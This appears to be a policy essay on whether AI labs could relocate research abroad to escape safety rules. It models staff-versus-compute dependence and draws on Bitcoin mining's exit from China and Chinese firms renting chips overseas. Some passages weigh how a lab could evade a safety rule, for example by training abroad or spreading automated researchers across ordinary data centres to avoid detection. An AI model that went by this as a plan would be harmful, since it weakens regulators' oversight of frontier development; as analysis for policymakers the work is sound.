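For a lab that is thinking of moving, another part of Whitfill and Wu's model matters more than either estimate. They suppose that somebody invents an AI that can fully replace a human AI researcher. From then on, a lab's research labour is

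L = H + A × I/c.

H is human labour, I is inference compute, A is the quality of the lab's algorithms, and c is the compute one AI researcher needs. The last term in the formula is the number of AI researchers the lab can run at once.

This term is the basis for Chan and colleagues' estimate that one developer could run millions of AI researchers. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation leaves no compute for customers.

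Once a lab has automated its research, human staff become easy to replace, because the lab can run another copy of its AI researcher when someone leaves. Losing chips then reduces both the lab's experiments and its labour, since its AI researchers also run on those chips.

The following example illustrates the size of the effect with invented numbers, not Whitfill and Wu's. Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and both start at 1. In one version of the move, the lab keeps its compute but 60% of its human staff refuse to go. In the other, all the staff move but the lab loses half its compute, for both experiments and inference. The table gives the resulting fall in research effort.

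| Elasticity | 60% of staff lost, all labour human | 60% of staff lost, AI supplies 90% of labour | Compute halved, all labour human | Compute halved, AI supplies 90% of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 33% | 3% | 27% | 48% |
| 0.89 | 38% | 3% | 30% | 48% |
| 0 | 60% | 6% | 50% | 50% |

If people do all the research, losing 60% of them cuts labour from 1 to 0.4. If AI supplies 90% of the labour, the same loss cuts it only to 0.94, because people supply just 0.1. Halving compute doesn't affect labour when the workforce is all human, but cuts it to 0.55 when the workforce is 90% AI. The bottom row counts near-frontier experiments and assumes that the lab keeps training models of the same size. Research effort then equals the smaller of labour and the number of experiments.

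The elasticity, σ, matters a great deal for Whitfill and Wu's own question, which is whether progress could run away on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, their model allows this only if new ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible. The elasticity hardly matters for a single loss of staff in a largely automated lab, where the resulting loss is between 3% and 6% whichever value is right. That figure is small because of the labour equation, which Whitfill and Wu assumed without testing. Their data cover years in which they assume AI did no research.

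In the same example, the automated lab depends much more on compute than on staff. If it lost 60% of its staff, it could restore its labour by adding about 7% to the compute that runs its AI researchers. If it lost half of its compute, it would need five and a half times as many people as before to restore its labour, and it would still have only half of its research compute.

Even partial automation makes losing staff matter less relative to losing compute. If AI supplied 26% of the labour in the example, which is Anthropic's figure for August, losing 60% of the staff would reduce research output by 23% and losing half of the compute would reduce it by 32%, at an elasticity of 2.58. Anthropic's figure may not be a share of labour, so this is only a rough indication that compute may already be the bigger loss.

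Relocating the whole company might mean losing both staff and compute. At the estimate of 2.58, an all-human lab that lost 60% of its staff and half of its compute would lose 55% of its research effort. A lab where AI supplies 90% of the labour would lose about 50%, so automation would barely reduce the loss. It would reduce the loss more if the lab kept its chips. Automation matters less for moving workloads alone, because the staff stay where they are. That kind of move depends mainly on whether the other country has enough chips.

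Some of the table's assumptions favour one input over the other. Cunningham and colleagues explain that, if a lab minimises its costs, an input's share of spending shows how strongly output responds to a small change in that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour is given a weight of a third instead of a half, with an elasticity of 2.58, losing 60% of an all-human staff reduces output by 22% instead of 33%. Halving compute reduces it by 35% instead of 27%.

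The percentages are also cuts in effort, and progress may slow by less. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so Whitfill and Wu raise effort to a power of at most 1 before calculating how fast algorithms improve. If that power were 0.5, cutting effort by a third would slow progress by 18%.

A lab with fewer chips could also respond by training smaller models. In the version of the model that counts near-frontier experiments, an all-human lab that halved both its research compute and the size of its training runs could run as many experiments as before and would lose no research effort, though its models would be weaker than those of rivals that kept their chips. A lab where AI supplied 90% of the labour would still lose 45% of its research effort, because it could run only half as many AI researchers.

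Better algorithms could make up for some of the loss. If efficiency doubles every eight months, a lab that has lost half of its inference compute could run its original number of AI researchers again after eight months, though by then its rivals could run twice as many as before. Chan and colleagues also point out that such gains don't relieve a shortage of near-frontier experiments, because they make training and experiments more efficient by the same proportion.

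### Work that only people can do

The labour equation adds people and AI copies together as if they were interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this kind of sum implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same reasoning, a million copies of a model with poor research judgement may not replace one person with good judgement.

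Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks. AI labour adds to human labour on some tasks but contributes nothing to the rest, however many copies the lab runs. The tasks are complements, so a lab cannot make up for neglecting one by doing more of another.

Suppose that AI does 90% of the tasks, that people must do the rest, and that the elasticity between tasks is 0.5. These numbers are again invented for illustration. With that elasticity, Tadepalli's formula becomes quite simple:

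1/R = 0.9/m + 0.1/h.

R is research output, m is the machine input to each automated task, and h is the human input to each human task. If h is 1 and m is 100, 1/R is 0.009 + 0.1, or 0.109. If 60% of the staff leave, h falls to 0.4 and 1/R rises to 0.259, so output falls by 58%. If the lab instead loses half its machine input, 1/R rises only to 0.118, and output falls by 8%.

The talent anchor therefore disappears under the labour equation but remains in the task-based model, even though AI does nine tenths of the work in both. Under the labour equation, the lab can use spare compute to replace anyone who leaves. Spare compute adds little in the task-based model, because the automated tasks already have plenty and the human tasks can't use it. Tadepalli proves that even unlimited compute can't raise research output above a ceiling proportional to the number of people, so if 60% of the staff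 leave, the ceiling drops by 60%. In this example the ceiling is 100 times what the staff could produce without AI, and the lab already produces 92 times that amount.

This makes the argument that automation could tighten a lab's ties to its researchers more precise. But the result depends on how much machine labour the lab has and how many tasks remain for people. In the next table, the elasticity between tasks is always 0.5, and the second column gives total machine input as a multiple of total human input. In the example above, that multiple is 900 rather than 100, because the machines cover nine times as many tasks as people do.

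| Tasks done by AI | Total machine input relative to human input | Output lost if 60% of staff leave | Output lost if machine input halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 times | 58% | 8% |
| 90% | 100 times | 45% | 31% |
| 95% | 900 times | 52% | 22% |
| 99% | 900 times | 11% | 48% |

Losing people matters more than losing compute when AI does 90% of the tasks, but less when it does 99%. At 99%, the same number of people have a tenth as many tasks to cover, so each task gets ten times as much human attention, and losing some of it matters less. The last few percentage points of automation therefore reduce a lab's dependence on its people more than the progress from 90% to 95% does.

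Nobody has estimated the elasticity between research tasks. Tadepalli uses 0.61, taken from a model of how AI affects the whole economy, and allows for anything from 0 to 0.83. At 0.61, with 90% of tasks automated and 900 times as much machine input, losing 60% of the staff would cut output by 49%, and halving machine input would cut it by 23%. Losing the staff would still reduce output more, but by a smaller margin.

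Tadepalli also estimates how quickly the human tasks are disappearing, using METR's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that was left for people. At Tadepalli's rate of one doubling every 131 days, the human share would fall from 10% to 1% in about eleven months. Across Tadepalli's range of assumptions about how task lengths are distributed, this would take between eight months and a little over two years.

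The 60% estimate is fragile. It comes from the 15 tasks in METR's collection that took people more than four hours and had measured times. Those tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, unlike choosing a lab's next research direction. The model also assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, but a short decision requiring good judgement might remain a human task long after AI can handle month-long programming projects.

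Losing chips could also prolong a lab's dependence on people. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more training compute. If a move stopped a lab's training compute from growing, and software kept improving at the same rate, the fall from 10% to 1% would take about two years instead of eleven months. This is an inference from Tadepalli's figures and ignores any new models the lab could license from others.

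The task-based model also has a large gap. It counts only inference compute and leaves out experiments, as Tadepalli acknowledges. Its 8% figure for halving machine input is therefore too low for a lab that would also lose half of its experiments. One way to fill the gap is to put the task-based output into Whitfill and Wu's formula in place of labour. With 90% of tasks automated, 900 times as much machine input as human input, and an elasticity of 2.58 between labour and research compute, losing 60% of the staff reduces research effort by 31%, and halving all compute reduces it by 30%. If that elasticity is zero, the reductions are 58% and 50%. Staff and compute would both make such a lab hard to move.

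Tadepalli's model also never reaches full automation. If AI could do every task, losing the human staff would hardly reduce research effort. Halving all compute would halve research effort at any elasticity, because experiments and labour would shrink together.

### What the labs could measure

Information that the labs already have could reduce much of the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any lab spends on inference for its own research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but because the starting share is unknown, this does not show how much of the company's labour now runs on chips. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists describe the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in their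 model.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare the results. This would be expensive, so they also suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, or with both.

For a move, the same managers could instead estimate how much progress they would lose if 60% of their researchers left, or if they lost half their compute. They would also have to say which researchers, because the formulas count all researchers as interchangeable. A lab might lose 60% of its staff and keep nearly everyone who decides what to train next, or lose only 5% and find that those were the people it needed. The formulas also don't account for how long it would take to hire new staff or rebuild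 the compute, and a lab could survive losing half its research effort for three months much more easily than for three years.

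## Bitcoin mining leaves China: an industry tied only to chips and power

When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, miners had to stop, hide or leave, and they had almost no local staff to keep them in China. The ban is therefore a rough natural experiment in how easily a lab could move once it had automated its research, though applying the result to AI labs is an inference. *The Last Cheap Watt* (2026), an article about where miners will go next, compares mining sites with AI data centres, but as competing users of electricity.

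### How mining works

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no bank to keep its accounts, so miners keep them. Each miner gathers recent payments into a block and searches for a number that gives a result below a set target when a fixed formula combines it with the block. No method works better than guessing. The first miner to succeed adds the block to the public record and collects new bitcoins and fees. The software adjusts the target so that somebody succeeds about every ten minutes, however many machines are guessing. Miners use machines built solely for this work, which need only electricity, cooling, and a modest internet connection.

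Mining firms can therefore keep their offices in one country and their machines in another, and they routinely relocate workloads. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* covers 49 firms with headquarters in 16 jurisdictions and operations in 23 countries.

Chinese miners also moved within the country every year. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that in 2020, as the rainy season made hydropower cheap, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while the share of Xinjiang, which relies mainly on coal, fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. The miners took their equipment with them, so they already had experience moving it when the government told them to stop mining.

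### The ban and the recovery

On 21 May 2021 a committee of China's State Council, the country's cabinet, announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading to limit financial risks (Reuters, *China vows to crack down on bitcoin mining, trading activities*, 2021). Provincial governments then closed the mines. Sichuan followed Inner Mongolia, Qinghai and Yunnan in June, listing 26 suspected mining projects (China Daily, *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining*, 2021). In September the national planning agency banned new mines and barred power companies from supplying miners, this time citing energy use and carbon emissions (Xinhua, *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining*, 2021).

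The network's total computing power, or hashrate, fell by 38% in June. That was roughly China's share before the crackdown, so Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021) concludes that Chinese miners stopped at about the same time. The hashrate was lowest on 27 June, at 57 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second (EH/s). By 21 December, just under six months later, it was 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). It set a record of 248 EH/s in February 2022.

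The table shows each country's share of the hashrate. The figures up to January 2022 are from Cambridge. Those for 2026 are from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), published by the data service Hashrate Index.

| Country | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% (declared) | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
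| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.6% |
| Russia | – | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

China's share had been falling for well over a year before the ban, so some of the later shift would probably have happened anyway. The recovery also doesn't show that Chinese machines were running elsewhere within six months, because miners in other countries had a strong reason to buy new equipment. The network pays out the same number of new bitcoins however many machines are running, so with 38% of the computing power gone, each remaining machine would earn about 60% more once the target had adjusted. BIT Mining, one of China's largest miners, both moved machines and bought new ones. It sent a first batch of 320 machines to Kazakhstan after its Sichuan operations stopped, then bought 2,500 more for its site there in July, according to bne IntelliNews' *How Kazakhstan shot to number three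 in the crypto mining industry*.

The six months therefore measure how fast the industry could rebuild elsewhere, whether miners moved or rivals abroad replaced them. The difference hardly matters to a government that wants to stop an activity and not just expel it. A safety rule can likewise fail because the lab it covers moves, or because the lab obeys and a rival abroad takes its place.

### The miners who stayed

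Some of the recovery took place in China. Declared Chinese mining was close to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 30 EH/s in September, more than a fifth of the world total. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many miners had probably carried on in secret, at first disguising their location with foreign proxy servers and later growing confident enough to use Chinese ones. They relied on small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. If this is right, the August figures overstate how much mining had moved abroad, although the American hashrate kept rising for months afterwards.

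Going by Cambridge's hashrate shares, miners outside China had about 148 EH/s by January 2022, almost exactly what the whole network had a year earlier. Most of the rebuilding abroad was therefore real.

Hidden mining has continued in China, which Philpot puts at about 115 EH/s in mid-2026, third in the world. That is more than before the ban, when China's 46% share of the network came to roughly 90 EH/s, though newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity. Any count of an illegal industry is rough, and Hashrate Index has to infer locations from mining pools, machine sales and the software that machines run (Hashrate Index, *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026).

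China has tried for five years to remove Bitcoin mining and failed, although the state has unusual control over its power companies and could in principle cut off miners' electricity. Philpot's previous *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) estimates that enforcement in Xinjiang in December 2025 took about 13% of Chinese capacity offline, but that operators mostly relocated rather than quit. In February 2026, eight government bodies renewed the ban and ordered existing projects to end, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

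### Why it took months

Mining machines are small enough to ship by the thousand and can run in simple buildings. In the Kazakh coal town of Ekibastuz, a builder in his twenties built three mines, which the Pulitzer Center describes as steel-framed barns on poured concrete. One hosted 10,500 machines for clients in Asia and North America. Miners could move without waiting for specialised buildings or persuading teams of engineers to emigrate.

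Spare electricity mattered as much as portability. More than half of American mining at the end of 2021 was in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky, and Cambridge suggests low-cost power, available hosting space and favourable state laws as possible reasons. In Fox Business' *US solidifying itself as bitcoin mining hub*, Alexander Neumueller, the lead author of Cambridge's industry report, credits the country's mix of capital markets and energy. Bitcoin mining needed hardly any talent, yet it still went largely to a country with deep capital markets. This suggests that the need for capital would still limit where AI labs could move if research were automated.

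Portability also had limits. Forkast reports that BitFuFu, a company that rents out mining capacity, had shipped 80,000 machines from China to Kazakhstan. When power ran short there, it abandoned its machines and bought new ones for the United States, according to CoinDesk's *Bitmain-Backed BitFuFu Abandons Mining Rigs In Kazakhstan Due to Power Rationing* (2021). It could afford to do this because the machines were cheap. BIT Mining's 2,500 machines cost $6.6 million, or about $2,600 each.

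### Hosts that changed their minds

Kazakhstan welcomed the miners for only a few months. Electricity demand there rose by 8% in 2021 instead of the usual 1% or 2%, and six regions had blackouts from October, according to Data Center Dynamics (2021). The grid operator began rationing power to the country's 50 registered miners, which together used about 600 megawatts. In November the mining firm Xive announced that it was moving a mine out of the south because of the shortages (McGregor, 2021, *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned*).

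On 5 January 2022, during violent protests, Kazakhstan's largest telecom provider shut down the internet, apparently on the president's orders. Fortune (2022) reported that about 12% of the world's Bitcoin mining power went offline within hours. Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region* reports that later that month the government cut mining companies off from the grid for a week, starting a day before a blackout hit parts of the country. Registered miners are therefore hard to blame for the blackout, though unregistered ones may have kept drawing power. The grid also had problems before any miners arrived. By mid-2026, Kazakhstan had dropped out of the ten largest mining countries.

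Other hosts have reconsidered. According to DW, Laos announced that it would probably stop supplying electricity to miners by early 2026, because they created few jobs and used too much power in the dry season. But Philpot estimates that Laotian mining grew by 60% in the year to mid-2026, so either the government did not follow through or the estimate is wrong. Ethiopia froze new permits in 2025 but honoured existing ones, and Norway turned against new mining facilities that year.

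An automated lab might face similar resentment. Like a Bitcoin mine, it would use a lot of electricity and bring few jobs, and the fewer researchers it needed, the less its host would gain. A government might accept this in return for tax revenue, influence or access to the models, none of which mining offered on the same scale. But a lab that moved to escape a known safety rule would risk its new host changing policy once the data centre was running.

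### What would make AI slower to move

AI hardware is worth far more per megawatt than mining hardware. A large Kazakh mine at the time ran 50,000 machines on 130 megawatts, or 2.6 kilowatts each. At that rate, BIT Mining's purchase comes to about $1 million per megawatt. If an H100 costs $30,000 and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a megawatt supports about 700 chips worth some $21 million. These are round figures, and they exclude the cost of the rest of the server and the network.

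At five cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity costs about $440,000 per megawatt. That is more than two fifths of the value of the mining machines a megawatt can run, but only about 2% of the value of the AI chips. Cheaper power can therefore justify moving a mine, but it is a poor reason to move a lab that can get enough power where it is. A lab also couldn't abandon its chips as BitFuFu did, or risk them in a country where the government might cut them off from the grid.

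The machines in a Bitcoin mine work independently, and the owner can switch any of them off at short notice. Ethan Vera, an executive at the company behind Hashrate Index, told Philpot that AI data centres can't yet switch machines off like this. A large training run splits one calculation across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a fault in one part can hold up the rest, and the site needs fast networking, heavy cooling and steady power. Such a site takes longer to build than a barn for mining machines.

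Mining machines also crossed borders fairly freely, whereas advanced AI chips often need an American export licence. China wanted its miners to leave and let their machines leave the country. When the government condemned mining in a planning notice, it also told officials to distinguish mining from cloud computing and big data, which it wanted to keep. Similarly, a frontier lab's home government is more likely to obstruct a move than to force one.

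Secrecy is another obstacle. A thief who copies a lab's model weights gets much of what the lab has spent billions to make, whereas stealing a mining machine yields only the hardware. A lab would therefore need to trust the owner of a foreign data centre, its staff and the local government, and checking all of them takes time.

A miner also has no customers to lose, because the network pays whoever finds the next block. *The Last Cheap Watt* points out that AI sites have contracted customers and stricter uptime requirements. A lab that switched off its data centres for six months, as many miners did, would lose users to rivals and might never get them back.

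### What would make it faster

A lab can move work without moving machines, whereas BIT Mining had to ship its machines by truck or plane. If a model has two trillion parameters of one byte each, the lab could copy its weights to another country in less than half an hour over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. If the lab already had secure, suitable chips there, its automated researchers could start work the same day.

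Automated research resembles Bitcoin mining more than a large training run does. One copy of an AI researcher may need a server or a few racks, and the copies do not have to be in the same building. Small experiments can run separately too. Because these AI researchers have no outside customers, the lab can tolerate delays and interruptions that users would not. As AI does more of the research, a larger share of a lab's computing could become portable, even if its biggest training runs stay where they are.

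Automating AI research could make evasion harder to detect. Chinese miners survived by splitting into small sites. A lab would struggle to hide a training cluster that draws hundreds of megawatts, but it could run its AI researchers across many ordinary data centres, where their work would look much like any other customer's from the outside.

Bitcoin mines could provide some of the space. Companies that own them have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, according to Philpot, and some are replacing their mining machines with AI chips. These companies keep the land and the power connection, which take a long time to get, but they still have to install cooling and networking.

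The main limit on a quick move would be the supply of chips. Miners in 2021 brought their own machines to places with spare electricity, whereas a lab that wanted to move its research within days would need a place with spare machines. Spare machines are harder to find than spare electricity, because anyone who has spent $21 million per megawatt on chips will try to keep them in use.

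## Chinese developers train abroad: when chips are the anchor

Chinese AI companies have already sent training jobs to data centres with spare machines in Malaysia, Thailand and elsewhere while their researchers stayed at home. They did so because American law kept the best chips out of China but, until November 2026, did little to stop Chinese companies from using the same chips over the internet.

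### What the controls cover

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required a licence to export AI chips above a set performance level, or servers containing them, to China. The rules have mostly grown stricter, but in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. The change did not cover the newer Blackwell generation.

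A Chinese company can't avoid the licence by buying through a foreign subsidiary. On 31 May 2026 the department confirmed that the requirement applies to subsidiaries anywhere if their ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports a dispute over whether this was already clear or firms had been able to buy Blackwell chips without a licence for 18 months.

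These controls also cover chips that never enter the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them and can ship them straight to Malaysia. The foreign direct product rule brings such a chip under American law if its maker used certain US technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. Every leading chip factory meets this condition. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that in December 2024 the department used the same kind of rule to cover more foreign-made chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the aim was to impair certain countries' ability to produce advanced chips.

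The rule is effective because very few firms can make advanced chips or the memory and machines they require. TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, three companies make nearly all the fast memory they use, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, notes that Japan and the Netherlands have tightened export rules alongside the United States, and that ASML restricts sales of its high-end machines to China. A lab can choose among dozens of countries for its data centre, but the best chips will come from the same few factories wherever it builds.

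### Why renting was different

Export law regulates the movement of goods. If a Malaysian company lawfully bought Nvidia chips and kept them in Malaysia, a Chinese customer could send it code and data and receive a trained model without any chip crossing a border. Renting chips this way was therefore not in itself a breach in most cases, according to 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese article from August 2026 on the growing risks of using computing power in Southeast Asia. Renting could become a breach if the customer was on an American blacklist or lied about who controlled it.

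The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by treating remote use of a controlled chip like an export of the chip. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it as of August. The Carnegie Endowment describes support from both parties and resistance from industry groups and foreign governments, which are wary of giving Washington such broad power over an international service. Cloud customers also rent chips for video games and financial simulations, so the law has to define which uses count. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will need to introduce a new bill. The annual defence bill may offer another route. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that in November lawmakers were trying to add several export-control measures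 to it.

### How much computing Chinese companies rent

The best-known case is Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had trained on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. He also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) from an Anthropic model. The Commerce Department then began to map how Chinese firms legally rent chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

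Larger companies rent too. The British firm Nscale has about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, and Tencent is to use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia (Financial Times, cited in AIAIAI.FYI, *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms*, 2026). In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, contracted data centre capacity rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts.

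Much of that capacity does not serve Chinese AI. No public data show who uses it, but *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) links 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China, based on known owners and tenants. The share would be at most 63%, if every unknown tenant were Chinese. Even the Chinese share is partly for shopping and video. In 2026 Thailand approved a $24.8 billion TikTok project, and an industry expert quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool* (2026) said Chinese internet companies were building both to serve local e-commerce and to get around the chip ban.

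For AI computing alone, Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China rents 23% of its total capacity abroad in 2026 and could rent 32% in 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report, puts the rented amount at the equivalent of a million H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The two estimates agree only roughly, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's whole supply at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and a million would be 36% of the central figure. On any of these estimates, Chinese companies together rent less computing capacity abroad than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

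The labs depend on rented computing power more than its share of their total suggests, because they use it for the most demanding work. People in the data centre business told the Chinese magazine Caijing (in an article carried by 华尔街见闻) that many companies had settled on a compromise they call "train abroad, infer at home". They train large models on foreign chips and run the finished models on weaker chips in China.

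### The rule of November 2026

On 12 November, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent more chip capacity abroad because they feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive would lead Washington to limit remote use. The Commerce Department released such a rule three days later, and it took effect on 19 November.

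The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds controls on chips based on who will use them, without Congress having to redefine exports. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre in any country needs a licence if they know that it will provide a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Those already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Officials will decide licence applications case by case.

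"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. Tencent's 6,000 chips in Indonesia would total almost eight times the limit even if a GB300 scored no higher than an H100. The limit applies to one data centre or to several networked to work as a unit, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

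Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files certain reports. An American lab can therefore still send work to Malaysia fairly easily, but would lose this exemption if it moved its headquarters abroad.

The rule exempts the recommender systems that shops and social networks use, so a data centre that serves ByteDance may have to know whether the company is using the chips to recommend videos or to train a language model. Morrison Foerster also calls the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal contestable. The public can comment until 19 January, and a trade truce between the United States and China ends on 10 January, so the two governments could bargain over the rule.

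But the effects began within days. Nvidia told partners it would temporarily stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, an industry insider told Yicai Global. Lenders delayed extending the loans of a company with a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese clients, citing due diligence. On 23 November the Commerce Department also put seven Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell them, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026).

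### What moved and what stayed

Companies did all this with human researchers. A lab can run its computing in one country and keep its staff in another without automating research, as long as it has a good network connection and a provider that will rent it chips.

The Chinese companies sent their training abroad and kept much of the lighter work at home, whereas Bitcoin mining might suggest that small independent jobs would move and large training runs would stay. Large clusters are slow to build, but other firms had already built them, so a tenant could start quickly. The jobs that moved were the ones that most needed the better chips.

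Chinese developers trained abroad because of another country's rule about chips, not to escape Chinese law, and their own government had little reason to stop them. A lab that trained abroad to avoid a safety rule at home would be in a weaker position, because its home government could still act against its managers and staff. The Chinese case is good evidence that moving the work is practical, but not that a lab would succeed if its home government were determined to stop the move.

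This case suggests how long a badly drawn rule might last. The United States began to restrict these chips in October 2022 but had no general restriction on their remote use until November 2026. A safety law that covered only training inside a country's borders would have a similar gap, and a lab could train several generations of models before legislators closed it.

Miners who went to Kazakhstan had trouble with the Kazakh government, but Malaysia and Thailand had not turned against their Chinese tenants. Wen writes that Southeast Asia appeals to both Washington and Beijing partly because it professes neutrality and is ready to do business with either. That neutrality gave the tenants little protection, since the next shipment of chips depended on Washington. Moving to other host countries would not solve the problem. Garcia Herrero mentions Chinese deals in Japan already under review,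 and ByteDance's data centres in Finland, which the rule might cover.

The American government has less leverage over a cluster that is already running than over one that is waiting for its chips. It can't switch off a Malaysian data centre, but it can block the operator from buying the next generation of hardware. This threat gives an operator that also serves Western customers a strong reason to drop a Chinese customer. It matters less to an operator that has all the chips it wants, at least until those chips are out of date.

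### Chinese chips and a gap of some months

Chinese developers would depend less on American chips if Chinese ones were good enough, but they are not yet. Garcia Herrero reports that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform about 55% to 75% below the H100, which is itself no longer Nvidia's best chip. A lab would need two to four of them to replace each H100, plus more electricity and networking. They are also scarce, because SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, needs the same production lines for phone and car chips. An industry insider nevertheless told Yicai Global that Chinese companies would build new data centres with domestic servers in 2027, even if that meant slower progress and lower returns, because none of them dared to fall behind.

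China is closer to the United States in finished models than in chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American frontier, and Caijing describes Kimi K3 as close to the leading closed models in several evaluations and ahead of some. If compute were all that mattered, a country with about a seventh of the world's supply should be further behind. One explanation is that Chinese labs rented the chips they lacked. They may also have learned from American models, as Kratsios alleges, and BOFIT describes how the chip shortage pushed them to innovate.

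So we can't infer from the gap how much the controls achieved. Brookings attributes the gap to limited capital as well as limited chips. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in a single year. The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. If American labs now improve twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a lab six months behind is missing what used to be a year of progress.

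### Would automated research need the newest chips?

Automating AI research would almost certainly require more chips. Suppose a Chinese lab rents 23% of its compute abroad, the national average, and loses all of it. Under Whitfill and Wu's formula, with equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, its research effort falls by 12% if people do all the research and by 22% if AI supplies nine tenths of the labour. The true loss would probably be larger, because the rented chips are better than the lab's other chips.

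It is less clear whether these have to be the newest chips. An AI researcher is a trained model being run, and many Chinese chips are made for running models. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review* describes newer Chinese chipmakers trying to match Nvidia's 4090, which it treats as a chip for running models, rather than the chips used to train frontier models. A lab could run its AI researchers on domestic chips and save its best foreign chips for experiments and training, much as Chinese labs already divide their work.

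The size of the models counts against this. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a single copy would fill the memory of about 117 chips like the 4090, or 35 H100s, but only ten GB300s. One copy can serve many AI researchers at once, but the more chips it is spread over, the more time they spend exchanging data. Smaller models would fit on weaker chips and might be good enough for routine experiments, though probably not for the hardest research.

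The November limit would also restrict automated research less than training. Dividing OpenAI's estimated token output by its stock of chips suggests that 760 H100s could run several thousand AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. A Chinese lab could rent that many chips from a foreign data centre without triggering the new end-use licence requirement. But running the AI researchers would leave hardly any compute there for experiments, so the lab would have to run those elsewhere.

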